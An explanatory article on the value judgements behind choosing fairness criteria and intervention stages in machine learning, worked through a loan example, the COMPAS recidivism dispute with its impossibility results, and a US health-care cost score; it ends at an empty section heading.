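# Value judgements in choosing fairness interventions in machine learning pipelines

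## Fairness criteria, points of intervention and what counts as a value judgement

Fairness interventions are changes that developers make to a machine learning system so that it treats groups of people, such as women and men, more equally. These systems use records of other people to estimate something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices act on the estimates. A developer who finds that a system treats groups unequally can change the data it learns from (pre-processing), the procedure by which it learns (in-processing) or the outputs it produces (post-processing). *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 341 studies, which lists 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing.

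Much of the field treats the choice of a fairness criterion as an ethical matter and the choice of where to intervene as a technical one. Researchers disagree about whether that division is justified, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. Long before she applied, someone at the bank collected records of past loans, including some features of each borrower and how the loan ended. These records are partial because a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. If earlier loan officers turned away most applicants from one part of town, the records contain little about how people from there repay.

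Someone also chose the target, or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. *AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020) gives the example of a credit model whose features are income, education level and occupation, and whose target is default three years later. The bank could instead have picked a single missed payment or the profit on the account, and the same applicant might look safe by one target and risky by another. The target is often a proxy for something that nobody recorded. Arrests, for example, are a biased proxy for crime because police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol more (Mahoney et al., 2020).

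Next, in training, an algorithm searches for the function from features to target that best fits the past records. Fit is usually measured by average accuracy, so a small group has little influence on which function is chosen. For the applicant, this function returns a score, say 0.76, which is her estimated chance of repaying.

The bank turns the score into a decision by setting a cut-off, or threshold. Suppose it earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default. At a score of r, lending is profitable on average when r × 1 is larger than (1 − r) × 4, which means r must be above 0.8. Her score is below that, so the bank refuses her. If a default cost the bank only 3 units, the cut-off would fall to 0.75 and she would get the loan. The calculation includes the bank's money but leaves out her losses from a refusal. Software may apply the cut-off automatically, or a loan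 officer may read the score and overrule the cut-off.

Nobody in this chain has to use the applicant's sex, which is a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or nationality, by which groups are compared). Leaving such attributes out of the data achieves little because other features predict them, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Mahoney and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which chose areas for same-day delivery by their concentration of subscribers to its Prime service, without reference to race. In 2016 Bloomberg News found that same-day delivery excluded mostly Black zip codes, to varying degrees, in six major US cities.

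### What the criteria measure

An auditor checks the bank by comparing its decisions with whether borrowers repaid. The confusion matrix is a table of the four possible combinations. In the invented figures below, 100 people from each of two groups apply, and "positive" means that the bank predicts repayment and approves the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): approved, would repay | 64 | 40 |
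| False negatives (FN): refused, would repay | 16 | 10 |
| False positives (FP): approved, would default | 4 | 10 |
| True negatives (TN): refused, would default | 16 | 40 |
| Base rate: (TP + FN) / all | 80% | 50% |
| Approval rate: (TP + FP) / all | 68% | 50% |
| True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved who repay: TP / (TP + FP) | 94% | 80% |

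A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate two of the four counts. A positive prediction is good for the applicant in lending but bad for the person being scored in a court's risk assessment, where a false positive is someone wrongly marked as dangerous.

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for repayment and G for the group. Demographic parity means that every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

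P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank fails this test, with 68% against 50%. Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and asks that the true positive rate be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The bank meets this criterion because four in five good borrowers get a loan in each group. Equalised odds also applies the same condition to people who would default (Y = 0 in the formula), so false positive rates must match. The bank meets this one too. Hardt and colleagues introduced both criteria.

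Predictive parity turns the question round and starts from the people whom the bank approved. Among them, the share who repay should be the same in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

At 94% against 80%, the bank fails. Calibration within groups extends the idea from decisions to scores. A given score r should correspond to the same frequency of repayment whichever group the applicant belongs to:

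P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every r

If the bank's score had only two values, high for everyone approved and low for everyone refused, 50% of low scorers in group A would repay (16 of 32), compared with 20% in group B (10 of 50). Calibration, in the sense that a given score goes with the same repayment rate in every group, would therefore fail too. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this condition "predictive parity" and reserves "equal calibration" for the stricter demand that a score of 0.7 go with 70% repayment in every group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) described the field's terminology as "wildly inconsistent", and it has improved little since.

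So one set of decisions is fair by two criteria and unfair by three. The criteria disagree because the base rate, the share of a group for whom the target outcome is true, is 80% in one group and 50% in the other. To reach demographic parity, the bank could approve 18 more people from group B, but only 10 of those it refused would repay, so at least 8 of the 18 would default and the group's false positive rate would rise from 20% to at least 36%. The bank could instead refuse 18 more people from group A, but that would be levelling down, which is reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that when base rates differ, equalised odds and calibration cannot both hold outside special cases. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal justice, centred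 on this conflict.

Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They also objected that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups, since they thought a prediction that comes true for everybody can hardly be discriminatory. This second objection depends on the target being fair. If the recorded outcome is itself a product of unfair treatment, a perfect predictor reproduces the unfairness exactly. Their paper also shows that situations calling for different intuitive notions of fairness can produce identical joint statistics of target, prediction and group. An auditor therefore cannot determine from a table like the one above which of its rows ought to match.

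Individual fairness drops the groups altogether. People who are similar in the relevant respects should receive similar treatment, and the usual formula says that the distance between two people's predictions must not exceed a constant L times the distance between their features:

d(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

Individual fairness requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two people are. The formula doesn't determine, for example, whether a nurse with two years in her job is similar to an electrician with ten. Hardt and colleagues noted that a suitable measure is hard to find in practice. Individual fairness can also conflict with the group criteria. A bank that uses a lower cut-off for group B may equalise approval rates but give different answers to two applicants who are almost identical apart from their group.

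### Three places to intervene

Each of the three stages has well-known methods. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's open-source toolkit with nine correction methods and 71 metrics. The toolkit includes the three methods that follow.

Pre-processing changes the training data before training begins. Reweighing, for example, leaves each record unchanged but weights it according to the borrower's group and whether they repaid.

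In-processing changes the training procedure to optimise the model for a fairness goal as well as accuracy. In adversarial debiasing, developers train a second model alongside the first to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and they train the first model to make the second less accurate.

Post-processing changes a trained model's scores, cut-offs or decisions without changing the model itself. Reject option classification changes decisions in a band around the cut-off, where the model is least certain. Within that band, it gives members of the disadvantaged group the favourable decision and members of the advantaged group the unfavourable one. With a cut-off of 0.8 and a band from 0.75 to 0.85, the woman with a score of 0.76 would get her loan if the bank counts women as the disadvantaged group.

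Many interventions fall outside these stages. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) lists ethical review of the problem definition and involving the people affected among the possible interventions, but notes that the vast majority of research has gone into algorithms for the modelling stage. It found little guidance on choosing among those algorithms.

### What "value-laden" can mean

Critics of the technical view often call the choice of a method "value-laden". Philosophers of science have long argued over the same phrase, and Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, traced some of their disputes to its ambiguity. It can mean that values justify, motivate or cause a choice, or that the choice affects things people value. In a later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward adds that two authors who disagree about whether a choice is value-laden may both be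 right. It helps to distinguish three claims about fairness interventions, the first of which is not on Ward's list.

One claim is that choosing a fairness intervention presupposes a moral or empirical belief. This is clearest for the fairness criteria. Mahoney and colleagues describe two worldviews behind them, using the example of university admission. Someone who holds that "What You See is What You Get" takes scores on the SAT, the US admission test, as an accurate measure of ability and should pick a criterion such as equalised odds. Someone who holds that "We're All Equal" takes a gap in scores between groups as a sign that the test is biased and should pick demographic parity.

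That advice is somewhat hasty, because both worldviews are mainly beliefs about facts, and facts alone do not determine what a university owes anyone. A person could think that the test measures preparation accurately and still favour equal admission rates, because they believe applicants from bad schools are owed something for that disadvantage.

The choice of a stage seems, at least sometimes, to presuppose a belief in the same way. Mahoney and colleagues call pre-processing the optimal time to intervene because most bias is in the data, an empirical claim that could be false for a given bank. But an engineer may reweigh the records simply because the tool was available, and would then need the belief only to justify the choice if asked. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) extends moral reasoning from fairness metrics to the algorithms that optimise for them, and claims to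 be the first work to do so explicitly, so moral argument about the methods themselves is fairly new.

A second claim is that modelling choices affect people whatever the modellers intend. In Ward's example, local governments base evacuation orders on a team's storm-surge model, so the team's modelling choices affect human lives. In lending, if two methods lead the bank to approve different people, whoever picks the method helps decide who gets a loan.

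The critic's claim cannot rest on effects alone, because nearly every detail of a system affects someone, even the random numbers that start the training. The critic must also show that the people who lose out are entitled to a reason. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* draws a similar distinction for fairness criteria, between using statistics to show a difference between groups and explaining why anyone should object to it. The critic's claim also differs from one about motives. Philosophers discuss the reply that scientists could always avoid value-laden choices by choosing at random. If a bank tossed a coin to choose between two methods, its preferences would not affect the choice, but the coin would still determine whether some applicants got loans.

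The third claim is that an interest influenced someone's choice. A vendor that sells add-ons for other companies' models has a commercial reason to recommend post-processing. A bank may prefer a method that doesn't require asking customers about their race. The influence need not be conscious. Ward describes guidance that the US National Institutes of Health adopted in 2015 out of concern over the exclusion of female organisms from research, and notes that it shapes the work of scientists who are unaware of the values behind it. An engineer who uses the company's standard fairness tool is influenced in much the same way. Evidence for this kind of claim comes from memos, budgets and incentives, whereas the claim about effects requires comparing decisions person by person. An interest does not make a choice wrong, since the cheapest method may also be the best one for borrowers.

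### The stage as an engineering matter

People who build the tools commonly hold an opposing view, that once someone has fixed the criterion, the choice of stage depends on access, cost and scalability. Bellamy and colleagues state this view most plainly. A developer who may modify the training data can use pre-processing, one who may change the learning procedure can use in-processing, and one who can only treat the model as a black box is left with post-processing. Within those limits, the developer chooses by performance. They ran their nine methods on three datasets. On US census data with race as the protected attribute, reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy, while reject option classification improved fairness considerably but lost much more accuracy. They therefore consider reweighing a good option for those who can modify the data, and reject option classification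 a decent though brittle one for those who cannot.

Convenience was also part of Hardt and colleagues' argument for post-processing, which leaves a possibly complex training pipeline unchanged. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) write in *ABCFair* that the stage of intervention is "not a purely cosmetic distinction", but they mean that it affects who can use a method at all. An outside company cannot pre-process private data it has no access to, and post-processing may require each person's protected attribute at every prediction, which is often infeasible.

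Hsu and colleagues, most of whom worked at LinkedIn, give the fullest statement. They set the choice of criterion aside as too dependent on context and propose four considerations for choosing a method: how well it achieves the fairness goal, how well the model still predicts, how much group data it needs, and how much engineering effort it takes. On group data, they rank methods that need none as best, followed by those that need it only for validation, those that need it for training, and finally those that need it for every person at the moment of prediction. Their ranking of the stages by effort is nearly the reverse of the order Mahoney and colleagues prefer. Post-processing takes little effort, and a team can test it by attaching it to an existing model. In-processing requires knowledge of the model's design, and a penalty term that works for one model may fail for another. Pre-processing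 requires a close understanding of every feature and is hard to repeat across a large company, especially where one central team handles fairness for everybody. Hsu and colleagues tested nearly 400 variations on ten datasets and found their fairness goal hard to reach without any group data, so the considerations conflict.

Hsu and colleagues do consider ethics. They discuss the legal risks and social harms of collecting group data, so at least one of their engineering considerations is also a moral one. They also know of work finding that in-processing and post-processing can give the same individual different predictions under the same criterion. They accept that the choice of stage matters, but consider data requirements and engineering effort the more pressing practical issues.

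The stronger version of the view, on which the stage is purely technical, requires that two methods which meet the same criterion with the same accuracy be interchangeable. They do not defend this premise, and the reason to doubt it is predictive multiplicity, where several models score equally well overall but decide differently about individuals. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) examines how far this remains true of models that also match on group fairness.

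## COMPAS and the fairness criteria that cannot all hold

In the bank example, one set of decisions met two fairness criteria and failed three. A real dispute of this kind became public in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that US courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using criminal records and a questionnaire that covers housing, employment and drug use but not race.

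### The figures from Broward County

ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters kept only pretrial scores, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and for most of the analysis counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

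| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low score, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

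ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk.

Northpointe answered that this was the wrong measure. About the same share of higher-scored defendants reoffended in both groups (63% and 59%), so COMPAS had predictive parity. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated. For example, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reported that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

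Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's models showed lower accuracy. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that this model could properly include people with less than two years of records because it took time into account. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data, which many other studies reuse. If such a mistake leaves too many reoffenders in the data, it inflates the base rates and the predictive values. It affects the error rates less, because each is calculated among reoffenders only or among non-reoffenders only.

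Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates also persisted with a cut-off score of 7. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, prior record and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as large.

### Why both sides could be right

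Chouldechova showed that a score with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive predictions that are correct. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score catches pN × TPR of them. For each correct positive prediction there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

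FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of reoffending of 0.5 and 0.3, and a risk score has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7 in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 350 of them. Those 350 make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.47. In the second group, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 0.20. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

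A developer can choose which quantity will differ between the groups. The first option is to accept the unequal false positive rates. The second is to lower the first group's rate to 0.20 at the same PPV, but its TPR then falls to 0.30 and the score misses 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 150. The third is to equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. With a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, the PPV would be 0.78 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Chouldechova leans towards the third option, at least in some cases, and notes that a separate cut-off for each group is one way to achieve it. The first two options may reduce the disparity among non-reoffenders but increase it among reoffenders, or the reverse.

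The size of the gap in false positive rates depends on the share of reoffenders COMPAS flagged in each group, as well as on base rates. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white reoffenders, the same share as for Black reoffenders, and its PPV for white defendants had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23%. Some of the gap in ProPublica's table therefore reflects the lower share of white reoffenders that COMPAS flagged, which the identity does not require.

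Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect penalties under a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone with a high score the longest penalty allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties differ by the range (longest minus shortest) times the difference in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, with a range from zero to 12 months, Black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white non-reoffenders. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there the higher false positive rate would count as an advantage for Black non-reoffenders.

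### The theorem and its two exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. A score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are strict calibration within groups, meaning that scores equal the actual frequencies of reoffending, equal average scores in both groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores in both groups for people who do not.

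A few lines of algebra show where the two exceptions come from. Let a be the average score of non-reoffenders and b that of reoffenders, each the same in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

(1 − p) × a + p × b = p, or (1 − p) × a = p × (1 − b)

If a = 0 and b = 1, this holds for every p, and the score is a perfect predictor. Otherwise p/(1 − p) = a/(1 − b). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal.

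The theorem applies to every way of producing a score, including human judgement, so a developer cannot avoid the conflict between fairness criteria by moving from pre-processing to in-processing or post-processing. Amsterdam later faced the same conflict with a welfare check.

Demographic parity is not among the three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues thought it often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment, and Chouldechova found it hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending. It conflicts with the other criteria too. The share of a group that receives a positive prediction is

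p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the shares of the two groups that are flagged differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). The shares can match only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, and a score whose TPR equals its FPR is useless because it flags reoffenders and everyone else at the same rate. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but only if its true positive rates differ between the groups. For example, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a score that flags 40% of each group with a PPV of 0.6 identifies 48% of reoffenders in the first group and 80% in the second.

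### What the constraints cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what a court would give up by imposing a fairness criterion on pretrial detention. They assumed a decision-maker who wants to prevent violent crime but treats each detention as a harm equal to a fixed fraction c of the harm of a violent crime. Detaining a defendant is then worthwhile when their probability of committing a violent crime is above c, regardless of race. They proved that if the decision-maker must also satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule generally needs a different cut-off for each group.

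They then trained their own risk model that did not use race on 3,377 of the Broward County defendants and compared rules that each detained 30% of them. "Low-risk" in the table means people who would go free if public safety were the only goal.

| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
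| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Without any constraint, the rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The increases are relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under the unconstrained rule, and they are based on arrest data from one county. The calculation also treats every detention as equally harmful and, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out long-term effects. If months in jail cause poor defendants to lose their homes and jobs, for example, the table omits some of the harm done by the unconstrained rule. Within those limits, demographic parity still involves a real trade-off. About one in six of the people detained under it would be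 released under the unconstrained rule, and an equal number of riskier people are released instead.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also regard the single cut-off as a form of equality, since it holds everyone to the same standard. On that view, a court that rejects the constraints chooses one idea of equal treatment over another and also gets the lower crime rate.

### Whether the criteria measure fairness

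The theorems are a moral problem only if each of the conflicting criteria matters morally. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, observed that talk of a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes this, and argued against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, used an invented case to make a broader argument.

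Each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses this number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. Suppose room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in line with their chances, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the PPVs are 75% and 60%. The algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists, calibration within groups.

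The error rates differ because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has close calls. Nobody in room B has a complaint about that, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair, though they may be evidence of unfairness.

The argument concerns predictions rather than decisions. Hedden suggests that when an algorithm contributes to an unjust outcome, it may be best to leave its predictions alone and change how people act on them, for instance by setting different risk cut-offs for different groups when deciding bail. Another response is to change the social conditions behind the scores. Someone who accepts this argument has a moral reason to prefer correcting decisions to correcting data or scores.

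Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi question the comparison with coins, arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's score is an estimate from other people's records. Prior arrests also depend partly on where police patrol, and nothing similar affects the coins' labels. Hedden accepts that the coin case is unrealistic but answers that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. This works against the claim that every fair algorithm must have equal error rates, but it is less effective against the same claim limited to scores that courts use on groups with a history of unequal policing.

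Calibration, the one remaining criterion, is a weak safeguard by itself. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20% of Black and white defendants alike reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into categories with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everybody, but the court detains the Black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants.

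Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes comparing the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups, a measure closer to ProPublica's. Hellman distinguishes what to believe from what to do. In one example, a doctor recommends rabies treatment for a baby after a bat got into the house, although the baby almost certainly does not have rabies, because a missed case would be fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake differ. Hellman considers predictive parity the wrong measure because it helps a court know what to believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns how people act.

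For COMPAS this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the score leans towards false alarms for Black defendants and missed reoffenders for white defendants. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself. The suspicion can be mistaken, as in Hedden's rooms, where the ratios are 3 and 1. Hellman and Hedden are therefore fairly close on error rates, since both treat a gap as possible evidence of unfairness.

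They are further apart on calibration. Hedden thinks that a score with a different meaning in each group seems to treat people differently because of their group. Hellman thinks it mainly leaves a court unsure what to believe. But courts act on what they believe, and if a score of 7 meant a 40% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other, a judge who detained everyone with a 7 would jail people from the first group at a lower risk than people from the second. Hellman partly concedes this, because she accepts that unequal accuracy can be unfair depending on whether the errors help or harm people. An exam that gives some men better grades than they deserve is less troubling than one that gives them worse grades than they deserve.

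Hellman would prefer to make the algorithm more accurate, which may require using race in training. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, and a model that uses race can weigh it accordingly. Hedden also notes that calibration sometimes requires group membership. If the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a chance of 0.1 and every coin in room B a chance of 0.3, only a score based on the room would be calibrated. Hedden, however, would often leave the model as it is and change the decisions instead.

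### How close the criteria can come

An auditor might not insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens if groups may differ by a few percentage points. Their simplest result is a formula covering false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a margin of five points on each measure, 75% of all possible pairs of error rates are acceptable under this formula. When a group's two error rates are equal, its accuracy does not depend on its base rate, and the margin also allows many pairs in which the two rates differ. However, the 75% includes many scores that nobody would want, such as ones that are wrong about most people.

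They found no such formula when they replaced accuracy with PPV, so they used a solver to count the possible combinations on a grid. It found 3,640 under exact equality and 199,314 with a ten-point margin. With a five-point margin, many combinations were still possible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The two results are consistent because "nearly" can be loose enough to allow a five-point margin alongside a much larger gap in base rates.

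Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for lists of people that met all three criteria within the margin when 30% of the people on the list were wrong choices. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, such lists existed at every length. For commuting times in New York, where base rates ranged from 49% to 69% by race, they existed only at lengths between 5% and 55% of the population. For German exam results in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, there were none. The solver used everyone's actual outcome to draw up the lists, which a trained model could not do, so the experiment shows only whether such lists exist. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, propose a post-processing method that targets demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive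 parity together. In their experiments it improved all three with little loss of performance.

On ProPublica's figures, a five-point margin is just wide enough for both false positive rates and PPVs to count as equal across the two groups without violating the identity. If the results for white defendants stayed the same, COMPAS could have a false positive rate of 28% and a PPV of 64% for Black defendants. But it would then identify only about 47% of Black reoffenders, down from 72%. The identity does not show whether any cut-off would produce these numbers.

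The choice of margin is a judgement about how large a gap people should have to tolerate. Bell and colleagues say that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the context. When the score flags few people, a small gap can also be a large ratio. Rates of 2% and 6% differ by four points, but the second is three times the first. Defining groups by a combination of attributes, such as race and sex, tends to widen the differences in base rates and leave fewer options.

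Even a score that met every criterion on an auditor's list could treat the groups differently in some way the list does not cover. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, and measures the worst unfairness that can remain after a model satisfies the best m criteria. An auditor who can check only a limited number of criteria has to decide which differences matter most.

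### From a formal trade-off to a conflict of values

The theorems are about predictions, recorded outcomes and group labels. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that researchers and policymakers are too quick to read a formal trade-off as a conflict between the values behind it. The main fairness example is the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Considering only models that meet a fairness constraint cannot improve the best available fit to the data, and may worsen it. But different models can fit the data about equally well, which is known as predictive multiplicity, and if one of the best-fitting models meets the constraint, the developer gives up little or no accuracy. When a formal trade-off remains, its importance depends on whether the measures track what people care about, how the model works with the people and procedures around it, and what happens over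 time.

The doubt about measurement is serious for COMPAS because courts care about reoffending, but the data record arrests. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation and cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest five in six of the reoffenders in one group but only half in the other, the recorded base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, as in the worked example, and the criteria conflict. But the true base rates are equal, so a score for reoffending could in principle satisfy all the criteria. Arrest records cannot show whether this is the situation in Broward County, so a court there needs evidence about policing before it ranks the fairness criteria.

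How much the conflict matters also depends on what a court does with a high score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervision without custody and social services for released defendants as alternatives to detention. If a false positive meant an unnecessary meeting with a social worker instead of weeks in jail, unequal false positive rates would matter much less, although the formal trade-off would be the same.

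Fazelpour accepts that real tensions between values remain, and that looking at the wider system reveals new ones. A judge who has only COMPAS and a choice between jail and release must still accept one imbalance or another, but a legislature that can pay for supervision, or a police department that can change its patrols, has more options.

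## A US health-care risk score and the choice of what to predict

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a score that US health systems use to select patients for extra care. The score predicts medical costs, and the researchers could compare those costs with patients' actual health because they had cost data and detailed health records. Researchers who study COMPAS cannot make the equivalent comparison between arrests and actual reoffending, because nobody records the crimes that police never learn of.

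### How the score selects patients

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year.

The algorithm behind this score uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

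Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at the same risk scores between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Based on laboratory results and blood pressure readings, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

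### Calibrated for cost but not for health

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated within groups, using the average outcome at each score. The result depends on which outcome they compared.

| Average at the same score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
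| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute applied different criteria to the same target. In the health-care case, a single criterion, equal accuracy for both races, gives opposite answers for two targets, because the score meets it for cost but not for health.

Cost and illness give different answers because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers linked to poverty, such as transport, inflexible jobs and childcare. They also cite research on Black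 patients' lower trust in the health system and on doctors' perceptions of them.

In a hypothetical example, a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A white patient with a predicted cost of $8,000 would then have four conditions, while a Black patient with the same predicted cost would have five. A more accurate cost model would not close this gap, because it would reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

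*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Cost is also the right target for some purposes, such as when an insurer needs to set aside money for next year's claims. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) contrasts such uses with finding the people who would benefit from additional care, for which predicted spending alone may be the wrong criterion.

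### What changed with the target

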